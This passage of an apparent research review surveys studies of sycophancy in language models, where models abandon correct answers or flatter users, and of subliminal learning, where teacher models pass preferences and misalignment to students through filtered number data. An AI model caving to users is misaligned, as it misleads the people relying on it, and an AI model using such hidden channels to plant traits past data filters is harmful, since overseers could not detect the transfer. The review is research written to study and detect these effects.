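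The second half of this conclusion is less secure. The conversations used chat format, in which the Llama base hardly follows cues until the context contains some dialogue. Repeating the test after eight ordinary turns would show whether capitulation is absent from the base. The Llama base also switched about half the time when the user named another answer instead of merely objecting. Gupta and colleagues found that the attention heads they identified contribute to capitulation too. Replacing those heads restored 44% of the abandoned answers in Llama and 75% in Gemma-2-2B, so post-training doesn't seem to build this behaviour entirely from new components.

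Broader benchmarks also give conflicting results on what post-training adds. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to three open models at each training stage. The table shows the results for two.

| Sycophancy score | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers, OLMo-3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Gives up correct answers, Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
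| Agrees with the user's opinions, OLMo-3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions, Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Spares the user's feelings, OLMo-3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Spares the user's feelings, Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

SFT made the models less likely to give up correct answers but more likely to validate the user or avoid direct advice. Training on human preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, which gives little support to the common view that this training causes sycophancy. But much of the SFT data came from other models that had already been trained on preferences, so preferences may still have had an indirect influence.

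The pretrained model behind Tülu 3 gave up its answers 59% of the time here, although the same Llama checkpoint mostly kept its answers in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues used much stronger objections, with up to four rounds that included arguments and citations. They also had to filter out many malformed answers from the pretrained models.

### One weight matrix in ten of eleven models

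Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, looked for sycophancy in the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors v₁, v₂, …. As in a rank-one LoRA, each piece's output points along u, and its size depends on how much of v the input contains, multiplied by the strength σ. The leading singular direction belongs to the piece with the largest σ. Compressing this direction means reducing σ₁, and amplifying it means increasing σ₁, with the other pieces unchanged. For the input v₁ + v₂, a matrix with σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 2 gives 10u₁ + 2u₂. Compressing the leading piece by a fifth changes this to 8u₁ + 2u₂.

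Noël tested eleven instruction-tuned models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, the leading directions of one MLP matrix controlled how often the model chose the user's answer over the correct one. The companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports that compressing these directions lowered this rate by 31 to 77 percentage points, and amplifying them raised it by 18 points on neutral questions. Editing one layer failed in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël had predicted this failure because no single direction in the model's weights stood out enough.

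A leading singular direction has a large effect on a layer's output, so changing it can also damage other abilities. Noël found such damage under strong compression and derived a limit on how much the direction can safely be changed. The limit is lower for directions that stand out more. In one small Gemma model, a mild edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. The most important control would be an equally large change to the leading direction of another layer.

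The method chooses a layer from each model's own weights, so finding one such layer in each model doesn't show that models of the same family share it. Fine-tunes of one base probably do share the direction, because post-training changes the weights so little that it should hardly rotate a singular direction whose singular value is much larger than the others. The direction's effect could still change, because it depends on the layers before and after. One could test this by compressing the same matrix in the Llama base, Meta's assistant and Tülu 3.

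*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering worked best in a few middle-layer heads and less well in MLPs. This is compatible with Noël's result if heads pick up the user's opinion and an MLP passes on its effect, since an edit at either point could then reduce sycophancy.

### Sceptical personas

Steering can reduce sycophancy even with vectors that were not built from sycophancy data. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) uses vectors from a public library of roles. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual assistant. The paper compares the vectors for three critical roles with one built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test uses philosophical opinions, so it measures whether the model agrees with the user rather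 than whether it abandons a correct answer.

| Change from steering | Gemma 2 27B, log-odds | Gemma 2 27B, rate | Qwen 3 32B, log-odds | Qwen 3 32B, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

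The log-odds compare the answer that matches the user's opinion with the other answer. On this measure, the three role vectors had on average 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Building the role vectors required no data on sycophancy, but the group used such data to choose the steering strength. The Qwen result is also weaker than it looks, because random vectors had sizeable and widely varying effects in that model. The three role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average.

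Steering towards agreeable roles barely increased sycophancy in Gemma, where the Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator vectors raised its log-odds by only 0.03 on average. The Qwen results are inconclusive because the model already agreed with the user 84% of the time and one of the agreeable vectors made it repeat itself endlessly. A role's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Adding the vectors for two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen subtracting them reduced it.

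All the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. In Gemma, the critical roles had cosines that were zero or slightly positive, so their component along the sycophancy vector would, if anything, have made the model more sycophantic, and their effect must come from other directions. An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* took this as a sign that sycophancy belongs to a persona rather than to a single direction. The revised paper claims only that the vectors are geometrically distinct, since different directions can still act through the same later layers.

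### Is sycophancy one thing?

Sycophancy covers several behaviours, and some of them have separate directions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a wrong claim, praising the user and agreeing with a correct claim lie along different directions, each of which can be strengthened or weakened separately. Even a single test can involve more than one direction. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), steering along one direction during the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour, and steering along another during the answer closed 21.0%. Doing both closed 74.9%, nearly the sum of the separate effects.

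*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found a dominant direction common to three forms of sycophancy. Adding the directions for two of these forms to neutral activations reproduced 98% and 86% of the change in behaviour, but removing such directions from sycophantic runs changed less than 7%. The directions are therefore sufficient to produce the behaviour but not necessary for it, perhaps because the model also carries the same information elsewhere.

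A sycophancy direction may also capture something simpler than sycophancy, such as a tendency to answer "Agree". Yang and colleagues found that strong steering along their direction made models answer "Agree" even when the user's stated views called for "Disagree". Copying words from the prompt could also make a model cave, but *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives evidence against this explanation. Eight of the ten attention heads with the strongest effect were the same whether the user named the wrong answer or only described it.

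The evidence favours the view that the base model already has the mechanism behind caving on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training activates it in chat and then strengthens or weakens it. The mechanism is probably not specific to sycophancy. When Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2B's attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth, they removed 75% of the caving the suggestion had caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct suggestion had added. The group's earlier preprint found separate directions for different biases. These biases could still share attention heads, because the same heads can write different vectors for different cues.

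Only some of this evidence concerns separate fine-tunes of one base model. Gupta and colleagues compared Meta's assistant, Tülu 3 and their own small fine-tunes, all from the same Llama checkpoint. Yao and colleagues compared the behaviour of Meta's assistant and Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues followed successive stages of each model, while Noël studied models from different families, as did Kelkar and colleagues. The shared heads are therefore the main evidence for inheritance. Researchers could test whether Meta's assistant and Tülu 3 also share a sycophancy direction by extracting one from each model and using it to steer the other.

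## Subliminal learning: does a trait pass only between models with the same base?

Experimenters fitted a map to translate trait directions from one model family to another. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait without any such map, from data that does not mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered this in 2025, told a language model that it loved owls, had it write number sequences, and filtered out anything related to owls. After training on the numbers, a second copy of the model also preferred owls. Misalignment passed in the same way. Both effects largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

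The effect can be very large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher and 3.1% for the original model.

### The argument for a shared starting point

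Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why a shared base should help, which Zhang and Chen (2026) restate in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base and θ₀ + d those of the teacher, where d is small. The matrix J contains the derivatives of the model's outputs on the training inputs with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the base's by Jd. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

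ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. For example, take a model with two weights and one output, with J = (1, 1) and d = (2, 0). The output changes by 2, so the student's step is proportional to (2, 2). It includes the teacher's change in the first weight, along with an unrelated change in the second.

If the teacher was trained with one small gradient step on a loss for loving owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any training inputs, including number sequences.

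The argument has several gaps:

- If the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student sees, Jd is zero and the student learns nothing.
- The guarantee covers only the first step and a small d. After that, J changes as the student moves.
- It assumes plain gradient descent on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas most experiments use the Adam optimiser and sampled text.
- It assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A teacher that merely has an instruction to love owls has the same weights as the base.

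It also doesn't prove that transfer between different bases is impossible. Suppose the student has its own derivatives J′, and that a weight change d′ would give it the trait. Leaving aside the difference between the two bases' ordinary outputs, the student's step is ηJ′ᵀJd, and its inner product with d′ is

η(J′d′) · (Jd).

The inner product compares how the trait shifts the two models' outputs. Suppose loving cats shifts the teacher's scores for three numbers by (3, 0, 1) and would shift the student's by (0, 3, 1). The inner product is then 1, compared with 10 if both models shifted like the teacher. So a trait can pass between different bases only if it shifts both models' scores in partly the same way, which a shared base guarantees.

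### Tests in small networks

Li and colleagues extended the argument to many training steps. At every step, the student's update still contains a term of the helpful form, along with other terms that they treat as noise that averages out. They support this with an experiment in which a teacher learned to classify handwritten digits and a student learned to match a few of the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without seeing a digit or a label. The student classified 75.2% of digits correctly when it shared the teacher's initial weights, but only 9.5%, about chance, when it did not.

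This result may not carry over to language models. The extra outputs have random weights and no meaning, so nothing leads two networks with different initial weights to use them in the same way. But language models trained on human text all learn what the word "cat" means and, to some extent, how people use numbers.

A shared starting point is also not always enough to pass on a trait. Zhang and Chen trained networks on digits and pictures of clothes, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started as a copy of the original network and was trained to match the teacher's outputs only on digits. In two small convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. In a narrow fully connected network, the student's confusion rate was 41% of the teacher's. The change to the teacher barely affected its outputs on digits, which is the case where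 Jd is small.

### A steering vector in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied what the student learns. Their teachers were instruction-tuned models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a system prompt such as "You love cats". They measured two vectors on the prompts that ask for numbers. The teacher vector is the mean change in the residual stream when the system prompt replaces a neutral one. The student vector is the student's drift from the original model under a neutral prompt.

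The cosine between the teacher's and student's vectors rose steadily during training. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, it stayed around 0.1. Much of the similarity could come from the number task itself, so the group also subtracted the average over all traits from each vector. The cosines were still high when teacher and student had the same trait, and mostly near zero when their traits differed.

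Interventions showed that the vectors affect behaviour. When the teacher's vector was ablated while it generated the numbers, students trained on those numbers hardly acquired the preference. Students did acquire it from numbers generated by a model that was steered with the vector and given no cat prompt. Resetting a trained student's component along the student vector to the original model's value removed more than half of the preference, but not all of it.

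The group explains this by proposing that a steering vector has two kinds of effect. The cat vector makes a model talk about cats, and it also changes which numbers the model writes, in ways that depend on the particular model. Filtering removes the first effect from the data but leaves the second. A student with the same base can predict the numbers better by acquiring the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. In support of this, adding half the teacher vector to the original model lowered its loss on the cat teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction produced by the cat prompt itself.

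The mathematical argument also extends to prompted teachers if a prompt acts like a steering vector. Adding a constant vector to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias, so such a prompt acts roughly like a small weight change d.

The account predicts which traits will pass from teacher to student. Of 16 animals in Qwen, four had teacher vectors that never made the model name the animal, and students did not learn to prefer any of those four. Students also learned random steering vectors, which had no recognisable trait.

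### Do prompted students learn a vector?

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that when they steered the teacher, the student's drift closely matched the steering vector at the layer where they had applied it. When they prompted the teacher instead, the student still acquired the preference, but its drift did not match a steering vector in this way. They also trained a single vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, with the rest of the model frozen, and it did not transmit the preference reliably.

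Hadley and Gultepe's reference vector came from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the number task. A prompt to love cats may shift the activations differently in the two settings. Hadley and Gultepe also trained their vector at one layer, whereas Blank and colleagues added the student vector at every layer to reproduce the preference. Prompted students may therefore learn a roughly constant shift that a vector added at any single layer cannot produce. Using both reference vectors on the same students would help show whether these differences matter.

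The constant shift probably doesn't fully explain subliminal learning either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt differs between training and testing. The effect of a vector that acts equally in every context should not depend so much on the system prompt.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Blank and colleagues used LoRA for their main experiments. When they instead used full fine-tuning to train instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on numbers from prompted teachers, none showed a stronger preference than before. They conclude that subliminal learning is a low-rank phenomenon. Similarly, training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code produced more misalignment with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

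But their own results don't show that LoRA is strictly necessary. With steered teachers, full fine-tuning passed on traits such as talking like a pirate, though less often than LoRA, and the cosine between student and teacher vectors exceeded 0.3 for every trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. They used plain gradient descent, which had not worked for Blank and colleagues. It needed a much higher learning rate than Adam, so the earlier failures may be partly due to the choice of settings.

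### Failed transfer between OLMo and Qwen

To test transfer between bases, Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen. The table shows how often each student named the teacher's animal, with the rate before training in brackets.

| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | 1.2% (2.0%) | 5.2% (10.1%) | 2.6% (8.4%) |
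| Qwen to OLMo | 1.7% (1.5%) | 13.2% (11.9%) | 6.2% (11.3%) |

With Qwen as both teacher and student, the rate for cats rose from 2.0% to an average of 67.7% over six runs. When students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family were trained on the 7B model's numbers, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. A common developer and similar training data were therefore not enough for the trait to transfer.

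But comparing the students with the untrained model could hide a small effect. Several rates fell well below their starting values, which suggests that training on any numbers lowers them. If neutral numbers lowered the tiger rate in Qwen from 8.4% to 2%, 2.6% would be a slight gain. Students trained on the other model's neutral numbers would be a better control.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tests whether the ability to count letters in words passes between models with different bases. A Qwen teacher was trained on this skill, and students were then trained on its answers to ordinary instructions. A student with the same base became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters. A student based on Nemotron reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from the teacher before it learned the skill. Direct training raised the Nemotron model's accuracy to 80.9%,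 so it was able to learn the skill.

### Varying what teacher and student share

Models from different families differ in many ways at once, so Tang and colleagues varied these differences separately, using small pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write numbers, and trained students on those numbers. They then measured the probability that a student assigned to the animal's name when asked for its preference, and subtracted the same probability for a control student trained on numbers from the untuned teacher.

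In their work, "initialisation" means the random weights a model has before pretraining. In the mathematical argument, θ₀ is the checkpoint where fine-tuning starts. Two models with the same random weights but with pretraining data in a different order therefore have different bases. Only the rows marked "Nothing" in the table below have a shared base.

The group ran thousands of combinations of settings and counted a success when a student's probability was higher than every control student's. Gains are in percentage points.

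| What differs between teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Initialisation | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Nothing | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Pretraining corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
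| Initialisation | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Initialisation and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Size (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce. Among Pythia models that differed in both initialisation and data order, 5,010 students beat all the controls, while random relabelling of the runs produced at most 586 in 95% of trials. So none of these properties has to be shared for a trait to pass between models.

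Sharing the initialisation and data order still makes a large difference. In Pythia, the median gain fell from 35.3 points to 6.0 (17% of the original gain) when only the data order changed, and to 0.8 (2%) when the initialisation changed too. In OLMo, between 22% and 35% of the gain remained after each change. These percentages overstate the result of a typical run, because the medians include only successful students. The largest gains between different Pythia models also often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. OLMo students had hardly any such damage.

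Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher and which is the student. Tang and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from the pretraining of one Pythia model, made a teacher from each, and trained students from each checkpoint on numbers generated by every teacher. Some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse. A formula that multiplies a teacher factor by a student factor, with a correction for how close the two checkpoints are, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. So when a trait fails to pass between two models, the cause may be a poor teacher or a poor student rather than mismatched bases.

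### How both results can hold

Blank and colleagues found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, while Tang and colleagues found some transfer between every kind of pair. Both results could hold if transfer between bases occurs but is usually small. Gains of one to three points would be hard to see in the OLMo and Qwen experiment. Its rates had margins of error of up to one point, and training apparently lowered some of them by several points. Tang and colleagues also used matched controls and tried many settings, which made rare successes easier to find.

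The amount of data may also matter. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training students on one million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a preference for cats, a hundred times as many sequences as Blank and colleagues used. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student then named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student did so in 57% to 80% of its answers. Each setting had only one run, but two more runs per student on a smaller dataset showed the same gap.

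The small models in Tang and colleagues' experiments may also rely on simpler signals. To test this, they replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher put each number first. With teacher and student from the same model, this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers in a larger instruction-tuned model's answers removed most of the effect. Different models might well associate some of the same numbers with an animal, while patterns across a whole sequence are probably more specific to one model. But number frequencies can't fully explain transfer between bases, because OLMo relied on them less yet kept a larger share of its transfer when the base changed.

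Transfer between bases is stronger when the student is trained on more than sampled text. In a second experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text and was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These probabilities include those for the word "bear", so part of the signal is explicit. When students were trained only on the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names greatly reduced the transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, but almost none did when Pythia-160M taught the larger Pythia-410M. The hidden part of the signal therefore seems to depend heavily on a shared base.

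### Accidental links between cats and numbers

Hadley and Gultepe asked why a model's preference would affect the numbers it writes. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If associations like this transmitted the preference, a model from another family could pick it up. Alternatively, the links between preferences and numbers could be accidental and specific to one set of weights.

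To test whether the trait passes through learned associations or accidental links, researchers added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken learned associations but create more accidental links. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This supports the accidental account, although noise could also make a model easier to influence in general. Giving the teacher and the student different noise would be a good check. If the links are accidental, the extra transfer should disappear.

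Hadley and Gultepe infer that similar traits, such as loving lions and loving tigers, need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that related traits do pass on together. They gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities to love, and measured how much each student's log-probability rose for all 30 answers in the category. The result is a 30-by-30 matrix with the entries

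SL(z, z′) = average of log [p(z′ after training on z's data) / p(z′ before)].

The diagonal entries show how well each trait passes from teacher to student, and the other entries show side effects. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, often one from the same group. Students of a teacher that loved emerald gained more for "green" than for "emerald". With a teacher that loved vermilion, "red" gained 10.9 nats and "vermilion" only 0.2. A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss a large change in the student.

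These clusters are compatible with accidental links between traits and numbers. Suppose a random matrix M turns a trait's vector v into a shift Mv in the scores for the numbers. Random matrices roughly preserve angles, so two similar vectors produce similar shifts even though M has no meaning. The data fit this explanation. Zhao and Zhong steered the untrained model with each teacher's prompt vector, and the results were the best predictor of the whole transfer matrix, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. Similar shifts in the number probabilities also predicted transfer, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72.

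Each teacher in this study had the same base as its student, but the researchers repeated the experiment with five base models. The average transfer between groups of traits correlated across these models, with medians of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. Different models thus seem to arrange these concepts in similar ways, which fits with experiments that transferred directions between model families. The links from these concepts to numbers would then be mostly specific to each base.

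### Finding the trait in the weight change

If a student strengthens a concept that its base already has, the concept's direction in the base should be visible in the student's weight change. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes text and images. For each of 12,688 English words, they computed a direction τ from the original model's activations when it read the word. They scored the word by how strongly the student's LoRA updates ΔW write along τ:

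s = sum over matrices of ‖τᵀΔW‖².

For a rank-one update baᵀ, each term equals (τ·b)² times the squared length of a. So a word scores highly if its direction is close to b, the vector that the update writes.

The teacher's trait ranked first among all the words for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for every student. For the cat students, "kitten" ranked first. The traits ranked no better than chance for random updates and for students of neutral teachers. This is good evidence that the students use directions from the base, because the method uses nothing from the teacher or the training data. The result contrasts with Nadaf's misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, whose weight changes wrote to the persona directions only slightly more than chance. But a trait can rank high even if its direction makes up a small share of the update, so the two results may differ less than they seem to.

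The students may have learned more about the animal than about the teacher's feelings towards it. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students named it as a favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and in 3% if their teacher hated it. For cats at least, the students mainly picked up the concept, which is less than a behavioural trait.

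### Misalignment through harmless prompts

Misalignment is harder to reduce to a single concept. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Students started from the same instruction-tuned model and learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned even when they wrote all the training answers themselves and the teacher supplied only a probability for each token. This method passed on more misalignment than training on the teacher's written answers.

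The group then kept the teacher fixed and changed the prompts, for example to mathematics problems. This changed how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher still determined where it was strongest. That was usually the kind of task that had made the teacher misaligned, such as giving advice, regardless of subject. The student therefore inherited some of the teacher's specific pattern of misbehaviour as well as a general tendency to misbehave. All the students had the same base as their teachers, so repeating the experiment with a student from another family would show whether misalignment passes between bases more readily than a preference for cats does.
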